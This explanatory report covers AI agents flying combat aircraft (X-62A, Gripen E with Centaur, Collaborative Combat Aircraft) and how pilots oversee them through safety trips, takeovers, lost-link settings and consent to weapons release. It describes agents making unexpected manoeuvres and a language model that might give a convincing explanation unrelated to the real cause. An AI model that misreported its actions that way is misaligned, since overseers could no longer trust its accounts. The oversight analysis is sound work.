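ACE's developers loaded their agents into the X-62A in December 2022, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). SpaceWar reports that the agents that flew came from EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. The agents fought simulated opponents with simulated weapons, and a safety pilot was aboard to take control if anything went wrong. DARPA found some differences between the agents' behaviour in the air and in simulation.

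The X-62A suited this work because it can imitate the handling of other aircraft. Its software already separated the source of commands from the controls that carried them out. I-Connect007's *VISTA X-62 Advancing Autonomy, Changing the Face of Air Power* describes the main parts: a simulation system from Calspan, and a model-following algorithm and an autonomous control system from Lockheed Martin. An AI agent flew the aircraft for more than 17 hours in the December tests.

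A much older set of limits protected the aircraft. The Air Current reports that the X-62A monitors over 200 limits, using a system of "safety trips" that the school had proven in the late 1990s and left unchanged for the AI flights. A trip works in three steps:

1. The aircraft approaches a limit.
2. The system disconnects the agent and steadies the aircraft.
3. The safety pilot receives control.

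Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot and one of the ACE safety pilots, called the experience "disconcerting" because the situation seems to keep getting worse at first, then slowly improves. Safety pilots need to know this beforehand, since their natural reaction might be to interfere with a recovery that is working. Gray also said that every flight was "low risk", meaning no more dangerous than flying an F-16 normally. That rating reflects confidence in the trips, as he described the agents themselves as "completely unproven".

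The ACE team also wrote safety algorithms for the agents and sometimes changed the flight control software within a day, according to Breaking Defense (2024). The safety pilots could take over either by choosing to disconnect an agent or because the aircraft had reached a limit.

### What the flights against an F-16 showed

In September 2023 the X-62A flew against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. The team started with defensive manoeuvres, went on to offensive ones and finished with nose-to-nose passes. Lieutenant Colonel Maryann Karlen, then the school's deputy commandant, said the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour (DefenseScoop, 2024).

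If 1,200 miles an hour was the speed at which they were closing, they were covering about 536 metres a second:

time to collision at 2,000 feet = 610 ÷ 536 = 1.1 seconds

A safety pilot who needs three seconds to notice a bad turn and correct it can prevent a collision only if the other aircraft is more than 1.6 kilometres away. In the closest part of the pass, safety depended on the agent, the automatic limits and the pilot of the other aircraft. The safety pilot had to decide before then whether to let the agent continue the pass.

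FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that the agent followed all the training rules that human pilots follow in mock combat. The Air Force and DARPA did not publish who won. The flights are good evidence that a learned agent can dogfight safely with these limits and safety pilots, but they reveal little about how safe it would be without them.

The system also changed over the 21 test flights. Edwards Air Force Base reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software, an average of almost 4,800 lines per flight. A safe flight by one version is therefore weaker evidence about the next.

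*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists other gaps in the X-62A work at that time. The aircraft did not use real sensors, and nobody had tested it in contested surroundings, against uncooperative opponents or on missions other than air combat.

### The American flights in 2026

The Test Pilot School has since filled the first of those gaps. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that in April 2026 agents used infrared sensor data to carry out 27 intercepts of airborne targets over eight flights. An intercept requires the agent to reach a target, which is easier than defeating one that fights back. Two months earlier, The Aviationist (2026) described work on an agent for evading missiles, again with test pilots aboard who could disengage it.

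A parallel series of tests in April included software from 3Laws Robotics that is meant to keep the aircraft within limits set by the operator, according to InternetUA. Such software, like the avoidance software in the patrol experiment, can correct a command without disconnecting the agent. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2022) studied a similar safety layer that prevents collisions and keeps the aircraft inside a set area while a neural network flies it in formation.

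A trip hands the pilot an aircraft that was in trouble a moment ago. A layer that corrects the agent's commands avoids this handover, but it can hide the agent's mistakes by keeping the flight smooth. The display should therefore show each correction, or at least the total number.

The Air Force is also moving from one experimental aircraft to several ordinary F-16s. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an agent had flown an F-16 fitted with a new autonomy kit under the VENOM programme. The kit leaves the jet's core software unchanged, and the pilot uses a switch to change between human and AI control. DARPA plans to use these aircraft to test several agents together, and eventually to let pilots command uncrewed aircraft.

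The X-62A will also continue to fly. The school wanted three research ideas for 2027 and 2028 and received more than thirty proposals.

### Handing a Gripen to Centaur

Saab (2025) announced in June 2025 that a Gripen E had made three flights with Centaur, an agent from the German company Helsing. Sweden's defence procurement agency, the FMV, paid for the work. Centaur had trained by fighting copies of itself in a Gripen simulator (Sprenger, 2025). It fought beyond visual range, with the aircraft too far apart for their pilots to see each other.

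The pilot switched on the AI agent Centaur, giving it "full machine control" to conduct combat manoeuvres (Helsing, 2025). Centaur used data from the Gripen's sensors to approach the opponent and avoid threats.

On the third flight, on 3 June, the opponent was a real Gripen D with a human crew. The team varied the starting distance and speed, and in some engagements cut off data from the command system. Saab's Nilsson (2025) adds in the slides *AI on wings* that each aircraft had to stay inside a fixed combat area, with support from a radar aircraft outside it.

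Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies with ‘Centaur’* gives a different account, in which the first two flights took place in a simulator and a pilot followed Centaur's commands on the third. Centaur would then have advised the pilot on flying as well as on firing. Saab and Helsing both state that the Gripen gave control to Centaur, and their statements are probably better evidence because they ran the tests.

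Helsing says that a safety pilot could take back control at any time. Neither company said how the pilot would do this, such as by moving the stick or pressing a button, what the aircraft would do in the first second afterwards, or whether the pilot ever had to take over. The Gripen E has one seat, so the safety pilot was presumably also the pilot who switched Centaur on and received its instructions to fire.

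The aircraft's design gave some protection. AIN's *Sweden's Saab Lifts Lid on AI Fighter Agent Development* (2026) reports that the mission software, which includes the agent, is separate from the functions that keep the aircraft flying. Felstead's *Saab achieves a first, flying a Gripen E with Helsing’s Centaur AI* (2025) makes the same point about software updates. This separation should stop a faulty agent from damaging the flight control software, but the agent could still steer the aircraft into the range of a missile.

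### Who decided to fire

The pilot made the decision to fire, at least formally, and the weapons were simulated. But the accounts differ on Centaur's part in the decision. Saab says it gave the pilot instructions to fire, Helsing calls them "fire commands", Sprenger calls them recommendations, and TWZ's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025) calls them "firing cues".

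In PACT terms, Centaur was at level 5 (automatic) for manoeuvring and level 2 (advisory) for firing. Johan Segertoft, who heads Saab's Gripen business, told reporters that the pilot "is still the commander of the aircraft" and has more attention free for other work.

Separate levels for flying and firing are sensible, but the two tasks affect each other. Centaur flies the aircraft into a position that suits the shot it is about to recommend. A pilot who then refuses to fire is left in that position, perhaps closer to the opponent than he would have chosen. To judge the recommendation, he also needs his own view of the target and enough time to assess it. The companies did not report how long the pilot had, or whether he ever refused. Tests with simulated missiles also cannot show how carefully a pilot would check a recommendation in war.

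The rule that a human fires the weapons also seems specific to the test, because Nilsson's diagram of Centaur includes target engagement among the agent's outputs. Someone would have to decide whether to keep the rule once Centaur enters service.

Saab's slides give the result as "50/50…in May" but omit the number of fights. If Centaur won five of only ten fights, its true chance of winning could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 81 per cent. Saab dates the flight that focused on Centaur's performance against the Gripen D to June, so it is also unclear which fights the figure covers.

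### Saab's own agents

Saab planned more flights for later in 2025, and work on Centaur continues. Saab's next major announcement, in November 2026, was that it had been testing its own agents on a Gripen E for about two years. *Saab unveils AI agents for future fighters, tested aboard Gripen E* (Kolibowski, 2026) reports that one of them controlled the aircraft in long-range combat scenarios. Others assessed an area or the damage from an attack.

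According to AIN, Peter Nilsson, Saab's head of advanced programmes, told journalists that the agents were ready for operational use and that the Swedish air force might need "months, or single digits of years" to absorb them. Saab has not published win rates, the number of takeovers or a description of how authority passes between its agents and the pilot, all of which an air force would need to decide what a pilot may delegate.

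### Briefing a pilot on an agent without rules

A pilot can learn how a rule-based aid behaves from a list of its rules. Under the Cognitive Cockpit's chaff contract, for example, the pilot could tell from a counter when the computer's authority would change. A trained agent's behaviour depends on a very large number of learned values, and reading them would not help a pilot predict the agent's next turn.

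Centaur receives the mission plan and the rules of engagement as inputs, according to Nilsson's slides, but an agent may still break rules it has been given. Training makes an agent more likely to follow the rules, but only a separate limit can enforce them. The briefing therefore has to cover the limits around the agent. The entries for the trained agent in this table are invented.

| What the pilot needs to know | Rule-based aid: chaff | Trained agent: long-range combat |
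|---|---|---|
| What it will do | Release chaff above 30 per cent, then follow the agreed lower level | Typical behaviour, from recorded fights |
| What it cannot do | Release more than the aircraft carries | Leave the combat area, descend below 5,000 feet or fire |
| Where it works | Wherever the dispenser works | Against one opponent, from starting distances of 60 to 100 kilometres |
| How to stop it | Press the cancel button | Press the disconnect button; the aircraft then levels its wings |

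The third row needs the most care because the agent will still act, perhaps decisively, in a fight that begins at 40 kilometres, although nobody has tested it there. A pilot who knows the tested range can keep control in that fight. Better still, the software could stay off outside that range, so the pilot would not have to remember it.

Tested conditions also come with a level of confidence. If an agent completes *n* independent trials without a failure, the highest failure rate that is still consistent with this result, at 95 per cent confidence, is

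1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 21 trials that is 13 per cent, and for 1,000 trials it is 0.3 per cent. Flight tests alone will rarely reach 1,000 trials, so engineers have to rely on simulators, even though DARPA found differences between simulation and flight. The limits and the takeover have to cover the failures that testing does not reveal.

### A new agent every week

Saab called its work with Helsing Project Beyond. Helsing trained a new version of Centaur each week. Training took three or four days and gave each version about 30 years of virtual experience. Saab then installed the agent in a Gripen simulator, tested it and sent its findings to Helsing. In Breaking Defense's *In first, Saab tests AI-enabled combat capability on Gripen jets*, Helsing's Antoine Bordes called the ability to change the model one of the project's key successes.

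Frequent changes to an agent also make its behaviour harder for a pilot to predict. Suppose that last week's agent turned away from an opponent at 40 kilometres and this week's turns at 30. The new agent may win more often, but a pilot who learned from the old one will expect the turn at 40 kilometres and may take over at the worst moment when it does not come. The pilot may also take over too late, after waiting for a manoeuvre that the agent no longer makes.

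After an update, the pilot should therefore learn which version is installed, which tests it has repeated, and where its behaviour has changed. Engineers can find many of the changes by running both versions through the same simulated fights and picking out the ones where they act differently. Flying against the new version in a simulator for an hour would probably teach the pilot more than a written list of changes. A squadron that cannot spare that hour has a good reason to update less often.

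Updates may soon come even faster, leaving pilots too little time to get to know the agents. Saab told AIN that a new computing centre can run a one-hour flight test a billion times in the time its older computers took to run it 1,200 times.

An update can also change the agent's tactics. Nilsson ended his slides by asking whether the air force or industry should decide them. If a company changes the agent's rewards and the agent starts taking greater risks, the company has in effect changed the pilot's priorities. The pilot can fairly be held responsible for the result only if someone has explained the change to him and he has had a chance to refuse it.

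### Measuring pilots' trust

ACE tried to measure whether pilots trusted an agent while it was flying. In *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022) had nine pilots fly nine short combat scenarios in a real aircraft. Each pilot managed a mission task while monitoring an agent in a dogfight. The researchers recorded how often pilots disengaged the agent, how their gaze moved between the task and the agent, and how hard they were working.

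The measures matched the pilots' own ratings of trust, but the researchers could not yet tell whether a pilot trusted the agent too much, too little or the right amount. This is hard to judge from how often a pilot disengages the agent. In a hypothetical set of 100 fights, an agent makes a dangerous mistake in five. A pilot who takes over in exactly those five has the same 5 per cent disengagement rate as one who takes over in five other fights and misses every mistake.

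To judge whether a pilot trusts an agent too much or too little, researchers also need to know how much trust the agent deserves. One method, proposed in slides published by NDIA, a US defence industry association, is to estimate this from the agent's earlier performance in similar situations and compare the estimate with the pilot's measured trust. The method suits an agent that stays the same, but after a weekly update the performance record comes from an earlier version of the agent.

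*Automating Flight Control* reports that in the programme's tests with an L-29 jet trainer at the University of Iowa, a safety pilot carried out the agent's commands. This is another limit of the flights, because pilots may well relax more when a person is at the controls.

The same applies to a later experiment that ACE partly funded. Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, tested a system that helps pilots divide their attention between the agent and their other work. With it, pilots performed better, had a lower mental workload and trusted the agent more. However, the agents' control of the aircraft was only simulated, and greater trust is an improvement only if the pilots had trusted the agents too little before.

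In *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (2025), test pilots outside the programme slowly came to trust an autonomous system as it kept flying more smoothly and precisely than they did. But in tests that deliberately shook the aircraft, they accepted larger and faster movements when they were flying than when the system was, although they knew it had finer control. A fighter agent will often need to manoeuvre violently, so a pilot may disconnect it because a turn feels wrong, even when the turn is correct.

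## Fighter pilots directing uncrewed aircraft

The pilots of the X-62A and the Gripen E sat in the aircraft that the agent was flying, so they could feel every turn and take over. A fighter pilot directing an uncrewed aircraft can do neither, and instead follows it on a display, perhaps from tens of kilometres away, and sends it orders over a data link that an enemy can jam.

The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme is developing uncrewed aircraft for fighter pilots to direct. Two prototypes, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, first flew in 2025. The pilot delegates a task and software aboard the aircraft works out how to do it, so the pilot does not fly the aircraft by remote control.

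### The October 2026 flight

In early October 2026, an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A in flight for the first time. D'Urso (2026) reports in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* that crewed fighters had flown beside both prototypes during the summer but had not controlled them. The Air Force described the pilot as an airborne "quarterback" who issued "high-level tactical directives". The YFQ-44A's software turned these into manoeuvres and carried out simulated combat tasks.

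The directives have to be high-level because a fighter pilot is already busy. The pilot's other work includes flying the fighter, managing sensor data, assessing threats and deciding whether to release weapons, according to Tom's Hardware's *F-22 Raptor pilot successfully demonstrates command of 'wingman' fighter drone*. A high-level directive works much like a play in Playbook.

Earlier flights with the MQ-20 Avenger, an older drone that General Atomics uses as a stand-in, give some idea of what the controls can look like. Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025) reports that the pilot used a tablet to control the drone over Nevada in October 2025. The tablet worked with an add-on computing module that makes it easier to install new software on the F-22, according to TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission*.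 General Atomics' *GA-ASI and USAF Demonstrate Manned-Unmanned Teaming With F-22 and MQ-20* describes another demonstration, in which commands from the F-22 could make the drone manoeuvre, adjust its waypoints, set up a combat air patrol and engage an airborne threat.

These commands delegate very different amounts of authority. A waypoint command leaves only the flying to the software. A patrol command also lets the software choose the path and speed, and an order to engage a threat may let it choose most of the tactics. On a tablet, all of these commands could be buttons of the same size, so the display should make clear how much authority each one delegates, even to a pilot in a hurry.

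The October flight is good evidence that a pilot, a data link and the aircraft's software can work together in the air. It involved only one uncrewed aircraft, so it can't show whether a pilot could direct several during a fight.

### Larger tests, and more than one commander

Later tests involved several aircraft. Stassis (2026), in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*, reports that Shield AI's Hivemind software flew CCAs in formation for the first time and used tactics against aircraft beyond visual range. Aviation Week's *USAF Autonomous Fighters Undergoing Biggest Test Yet* reports that four of the aircraft were in their largest evaluations to date in December.

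The Air Force has also given the aircraft to an Experimental Operations Unit, which works out how to use them. During the summer the unit flew the YFQ-44A alongside crewed fighters from Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, according to AIN's *U.S. Air Force Extends Collaborative Combat Aircraft Trials* (2026). In one of its exercises, operators on the ground used a rugged laptop to upload mission plans, start the taxi and take-off, and give the aircraft tasks in flight, as TWZ's *YFQ-44 Fury Fighter Drone Wraps Contested Operations Test* describes. DefenseScoop reports that the YFQ-42A has also taken commands from a ground operator.

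An uncrewed aircraft can have more than one commander, which the older schemes did not have to deal with. In PACT, for instance, a single pilot sets every authorisation level. Suppose a ground operator orders a CCA home because it is low on fuel, while the fighter pilot orders it to stay on patrol. The plan has to state whose order takes priority, and both people have to know this, or the pilot may count on help from an aircraft that is already leaving.

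### Flight software and mission autonomy software

The CCAs carry two kinds of software. Flight software keeps the aircraft stable, manages the engine, and handles take-off and landing. Mission autonomy software determines where the aircraft should go and what it should do there. A standard owned by the US government, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, specifies how the two connect, so the Air Force can put one company's mission software on another company's aircraft.

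The U.S. Air Force's *Edwards mission benefits from Air Force move to CCA open architecture* (2026) reports that Collins supplied mission software for the YFQ-42A and Shield AI for the YFQ-44A. According to Anduril's *YFQ-44A Flies with Mission Autonomy Software* (2026), in a test later that month the YFQ-44A took off and flew itself to a designated point, where Shield AI's Hivemind switched on. The aircraft also used Anduril's own mission software on that flight.

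This separation lets the Air Force replace a poor agent without replacing the aircraft, but two aircraft that look identical on the pilot's display may behave differently. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Coming Soon* quotes Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, who commands the Experimental Operations Unit, as saying that the capabilities of the different programs and aircraft are "not equal". Pilots therefore need to know which agent they are directing, as with the weekly versions of Centaur.

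Any limit that protects people, such as a minimum distance from crewed aircraft, should be enforced outside the mission software, as the X-62A's safety trips are, so that it stays the same whichever agent the Air Force installs.

### What the crew loads before take-off

An aircraft that may lose contact with its pilot needs most of its instructions in advance. This table gives invented examples of four kinds of setting.

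| Setting | Example | What the software may still choose |
|---|---|---|
| Airspace limits | Stay inside the patrol area, between 20,000 and 35,000 feet | The path within those limits |
| Rules of engagement | Request permission to fire only at an aircraft that two sensors identify as hostile; never fire without it | When to make the request |
| Permitted tactics | Evade missiles freely; stay at least 2 kilometres from crewed aircraft | Which manoeuvre to use |
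| Lost-link behaviour | Continue for two minutes, then fly to a waiting point | How to avoid threats on the way |

The second row is the hardest to write. Commanders write rules of engagement for people, using terms such as "hostile intent" that call for judgement. Before software can use such a rule, someone must translate it into things that sensors can measure, such as an aircraft's speed, its course and whether it answers a radio call. An airliner with a broken radio might meet all three conditions. Whoever translates the rule greatly influences what the aircraft will do, so the commander should check the translation as well as the original.

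Autonomy software can make mistakes even when keeping an aircraft within an airspace limit. In *A Rulebook for Surprises* (2026), Major Greg Search, a test pilot and the first in the Air Force to operate a CCA, describes the software's first live flight on one of these aircraft. The agent had to hold a height and a speed inside an area on the map and work out which way to turn to stay there. It made an inappropriate turn, and Search overrode it with a heading the team had planned beforehand, to reduce the risk of a collision.

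Search provides a second example of unexpected behaviour without a malfunction. If one corner of a patrol area becomes unavailable, a human pilot would simply adjust the route. An agent might instead stop following the boundary and cut across the area to cover more ground. It would still be obeying its limits, but a pilot who expected it near the edge would look in the wrong place.

### One lost link, step by step

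When older drones lose contact, they may fly a triangle until they approach minimum fuel and then return to base, according to an article in Air & Space Forces Magazine that sets out a framework from the Mitchell Institute, an air power think tank. An enemy who wants to shoot them down can predict this simple behaviour. The article argues that aircraft in defended airspace will need a better response when they lose their link.

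In a hypothetical case, an F-22 pilot has sent a CCA to patrol 60 kilometres ahead. The CCA requests permission to fire at an aircraft, but an enemy jams the link before the pilot answers.

| Time after jamming starts | What the CCA does | The setting that determines it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Carries on patrolling | It expects a signal every 5 seconds and has not missed one yet |
| 15 seconds | Declares the link lost and cancels its request to fire | Three missed signals count as a lost link; no answer means no release |
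| 15 seconds to 2 minutes | Patrols while it tries a backup link | The last order stays in force for two minutes |
| 2 minutes | Leaves for a waiting point along a fixed corridor | Route and height for a lost link |
| 6 minutes | Detours round a radar that has appeared near the corridor | Detours of up to 10 kilometres allowed |
| 10 minutes | Circles at the waiting point | Wait until fuel falls to 1,100 kilograms |
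| 30 minutes | Flies home | Minimum fuel for the return |

The aircraft, flying at 250 metres a second, travels 3.75 kilometres before the software classifies the link as lost. A shorter time limit would reduce this distance but would also make the aircraft stop its task after every brief interruption.

The length of the wait follows from the fuel. If the CCA reaches the waiting point with 1,500 kilograms and burns 20 a minute, then

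waiting time = (1,500 − 1,100) ÷ 20 = 20 minutes

Suppose that four minutes after the jamming starts, the pilot learns that a rescue helicopter is about to cross the corridor. The pilot still has authority over the CCA and would order it to move, but cannot send the order. Everything the CCA now does comes from settings loaded before take-off, or from choices the agent makes within them. Even the pilot's last order lasts only as long as a setting allows. If a squadron planner chose these settings and the pilot never studied them, the pilot may not know where the CCA is going or when it will arrive.

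A link can also fail in one direction, so that the CCA's reports still reach the fighter but the pilot's orders do not reach the CCA. The pilot would then see the CCA turn away from the patrol and might conclude that the agent had gone wrong. A message such as "No orders received since 14:02, flying to waiting point" would prevent that mistake.

Search points out that crews of traditional aircraft know the lost-link actions in advance, because these are fixed and approved. An agent that can improvise may survive longer but will be harder for others to avoid. As a compromise, the invented plan fixes the route and lets the agent leave it only to avoid a threat, and only by a set distance.

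### Who may authorise a weapon

In July 2026 a YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120 missile over the Mojave Desert at a target that existed only in software. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* states that the aircraft "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator may decide to release a weapon. In PACT terms, weapons release is at level 3 (consent).

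In the same announcement, General Dale White, who oversees the programme, says the aircraft can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". The two statements are compatible if the pilot approves a particular target and the software then positions the aircraft, prepares the missile and chooses when to launch, but they would conflict if the pilot could specify only a type of target and leave the software to find one.

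The announcement also says that the operator keeps command and control of the aircraft at all times. If the link is lost, the operator can do this only through orders given beforehand. In *Autonomy and the Future of Australian Air Power*, Visser (2026) calls this delegated autonomy, in which a process follows set directions and rules without input.

US policy on such weapons is less strict than the Air Force's rule. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every shot, and "appropriate" leaves room to judge how much control a situation needs. Garamone (2023) explains in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons must also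 take appropriate care and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement.

The directive distinguishes two kinds of weapon system. An autonomous one, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous one engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The directive permits both kinds, but most autonomous weapons need an additional review by senior officials. There is no agreed international definition of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, so other countries may define these categories differently.

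CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year. The deadline fell in early September, as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* also notes, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. A new edition could change the definitions above. The Air Force could also relax its own rule for CCAs without a change to the directive, subject to that senior review.

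### Approving a target and approving a plan

A pilot can authorise a weapon by approving either a shot at a particular aircraft, which the pilot can see on the display, or a plan, such as "engage hostile aircraft that enter this area in the next twenty minutes". Both involve a human decision before any missile is launched.

| | Approving a target | Approving a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects the target | The pilot | The software, using the plan's description |
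| What the pilot can check | This aircraft's identity and surroundings | Whether the description is good enough |
| Age of the decision when the missile fires | Usually seconds | Up to twenty minutes |
| Number of engagements | One | Unknown |
| Kind of system under the directive | Semi-autonomous | Autonomous, if the software selects the targets |

The line between an operator selecting targets and software selecting them is not always sharp, because an operator may select a specific group. If the pilot approves an attack on four aircraft already on the display, the software may decide which to engage first without selecting any new targets. But if a fifth aircraft joins them, the approval should not extend to it.

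The difference matters most when the software makes identification errors. Suppose that it wrongly identifies one friendly or civilian aircraft in a hundred as hostile, that errors are independent, and that twenty such aircraft cross the area while the plan is active. Then

chance of at least one wrongful engagement = 1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18 per cent

If the pilot approves each target instead, and catches half of the errors, the chance falls to 1 − 0.995²⁰, or 9.5 per cent. If the pilot accepts every request without checking, it stays at 18 per cent. Consent to each shot therefore helps only if the pilot has some way to spot errors. The pilots in Olson and Sarter's experiment were not under attack, yet they often approved actions without noticing the conflicts in them.

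If every shot needs the pilot's consent, an enemy who jams the link also disarms the aircraft. To avoid this, commanders may be tempted to approve plans before take-off so that the aircraft can fight alone. The 2012 edition of the directive addressed part of this problem by barring a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform from selecting new targets if communications were lost. That rule leaves open whether an approval given just before the link failed still counts. The plan could settle this by stating when approvals expire, for example after 20 seconds or as soon as the target's track becomes uncertain.

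Software can also influence a decision before it reaches the pilot. CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover the whole kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it. A pilot who approves one of three targets on a display makes a real choice, but software may already have left a fourth off the list.

### Putting the rules on the display

Canada's defence research agency has developed the Authority Pathway, an interface that helps operators of armed uncrewed aircraft make such decisions. It leads the operator through the steps required for a lawful engagement and displays the rules, so the operator does not have to recall them under pressure.

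A cockpit display built on this principle might look like the following invented example.

| Step | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the target | Radar and infrared sensor agree | Complete |
| Check the area | Target is inside the permitted zone | Complete |
| Check for others at risk | Unknown aircraft 4 kilometres behind the target | Pilot must decide |
| Confirm authority | Mission commander has approved engagements in this zone | Complete |
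| Consent to release | Waiting for the step above | Locked |

This tells the pilot what is missing and who has to supply it. It also keeps a record that helps people decide afterwards who should answer for a mistake. The third step stays with the pilot because a sensor can measure 4 kilometres but cannot determine whether the risk to an unknown aircraft is acceptable.

If the radar and the infrared sensor are both wrong, the first step still reads "Complete", and the tidy display may make the pilot more confident than the evidence warrants. At two seconds a line, reading the five lines takes ten seconds, which a pilot in a close fight does not have. Designers must also choose between locking the weapon release and only warning the pilot. A lock prevents a hasty mistake, but it can also block a justified shot because one sensor has failed. For an uncrewed aircraft, a lock seems the better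 default because a blocked shot is less likely to lead to a crew member's death. That argument is weaker when the uncrewed aircraft is protecting a crewed one.

### Is it enough to approve or veto?

The Mitchell Institute's framework gives uncrewed aircraft considerable freedom to fly and manoeuvre, but human flight leads would "verify and consent to any weapons employment". Visser takes a similar position on the Australian air force. He argues that software cannot reliably weigh the context needed to choose which objective matters most or to decide whether to attack at all. He also argues that a person has to make the decision because responsibility and accountability come with command.

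Visser illustrates this with an imagined mission in which F-35s and uncrewed MQ-28 Ghost Bats attack air defences. When a new threat appears, a Ghost Bat recommends a change of formation. The mission commander checks the recommendation against the mission's priorities, adds limits, and lets the Ghost Bats make the small manoeuvres themselves. The scenario shows clearly how the work would be divided, but it cannot show that this division would succeed, because the commander has time to think and nobody jams the link.

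Verifying a request is also difficult because a CCA may be far ahead of the fighter, and its sensors may be the only ones that can detect the target. The pilot would then be checking the CCA's request against the CCA's own information, which confirms only that the two are consistent. To verify the request, the pilot needs an independent source, such as another aircraft's radar.

Search objects to how the Air Force trains people for this job. He argues that existing manuals and directives teach operators to approve or veto actions that result from pre-programmed rules, and that pilots learn to treat unexpected behaviour as a malfunction. An agent may do something both unexpected and correct, and a pilot with this habit will cancel it. If operators reject everything they do not understand, he thinks, their training will prevent the improvisation the Air Force paid for.

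He proposes a manual for supervising agents that would apply to any aircraft using the same control software. It would classify tasks by their difficulty for the agent, which may differ greatly from their difficulty for a person. For example, an agent trained to support ground troops over a rectangular area might adapt more easily to a strike mission than to supporting troops over an area of another shape. The manual would also use simulator results to estimate how reliably an agent performs each task, and compare its training conditions with those expected during the mission.

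This is a reasonable request, and the wrong turn on Search's own test flight supports part of it, since a human pilot would find it easy to stay inside an area. But the incident also supports the old habit. Search treated the unexpected turn as wrong, and he was right to override it. He had an expert on call and only one aircraft to think about, whereas a pilot in combat who tries to judge every surprise on its merits may take too long over the dangerous ones.

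A short test, agreed at the briefing, might help. If the aircraft is still inside its limits and its new path puts nobody at risk, the pilot leaves it alone and asks about the manoeuvre after landing. Otherwise, the pilot intervenes without trying to work out the reason. The test would have led Search to the same decision, and it would let the agent cut across a patrol area without interference.

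Search's position is also closer to the Mitchell Institute's than it first appears. He expects that an agent could one day control an entire flight, from engine start to the return to base, "except for target selection and weapon employment". He wants pilots to tolerate more surprises in how an agent flies, but not in how weapons are used. Flying and weapon use can still be hard to separate, as with Centaur in the Gripen.

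Jensen's unit wants to make surprises easier to understand after a flight. He would like pilots to ask a large language model what the autonomy software did at a given time and why. Such a model can give a convincing explanation unrelated to the real cause, so its answers would need to cite the recorded sensor data and commands for the pilot to check.

### One pilot, several aircraft

According to the Mitchell Institute article, it takes about 200 people to keep a single MQ-1 or MQ-9 drone patrol going around the clock. A fighter pilot directing several CCAs would have far less help. Lockheed Martin's *Owning the Skies with Integrated Air Dominance* describes a touchscreen tablet that lets one F-35 or F-22 pilot direct multiple drones. This shows that a pilot can send commands to several aircraft, but supervising them well is much harder.

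Search says people often ask him how many drones he can fly at once. The answer is one if he is landing it with a joystick, but potentially hundreds if he is managing patrols in fixed areas. A pilot racing to intercept an enemy might have time to give only one command every five minutes.

With four CCAs that each need separate commands, that pilot gets to each one once every twenty minutes. At 250 metres a second, an aircraft flies 300 kilometres in that time. The pilot has delegated almost everything, whatever authorisation levels the display shows. Search therefore recommends that air forces consider the pilot's available attention when they decide how risky it is to give a task to an agent.

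The average also hides the busiest moments. If each aircraft needs the pilot for a share *p* of the time, and these needs are independent, the chance that at least two of *n* aircraft need the pilot at once is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ − *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹

With *p* at 0.1, this is 1 per cent for two aircraft, 5 per cent for four and 19 per cent for eight. In combat the needs are not independent, so the figures would be higher. A single enemy formation could cause four aircraft to request permission to fire within a few seconds, just as the pilot has to defend the fighter. Some of those requests would expire under a consent rule, while a veto rule would let some aircraft fire without anyone having reviewed the decision.

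One remedy is to direct a group as a unit. In a Navy test, NAVAIR (2026) had a virtual F/A-18 direct BQM-177A drones to defend patrol areas. When simulated enemies approached, the drones responded according to their tasks, without a new order for each move. The formation flights in November could also lead to group control, which would let a pilot send four aircraft with one directive instead of four, though a badly worded directive would send all four the wrong way.

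Group directives do little to reduce the pilot's work in releasing weapons, because the Air Force's rule still requires a human decision on each release. If one pilot can properly check only one target at a time, a formation of four can fire no faster than that pilot can check, unless others help. A second crew member or an operator in another aircraft could take some of the requests, if the plan states who may approve which target. Brigadier General David Epperson, who commands the Air Force Warfare Center, said before the trials began that officials would study how the aviators responded as well as how the aircraft performed. The most useful measurements would be how long pilots spend on each request, how many requests expire, and how many deliberately wrong requests they approve.
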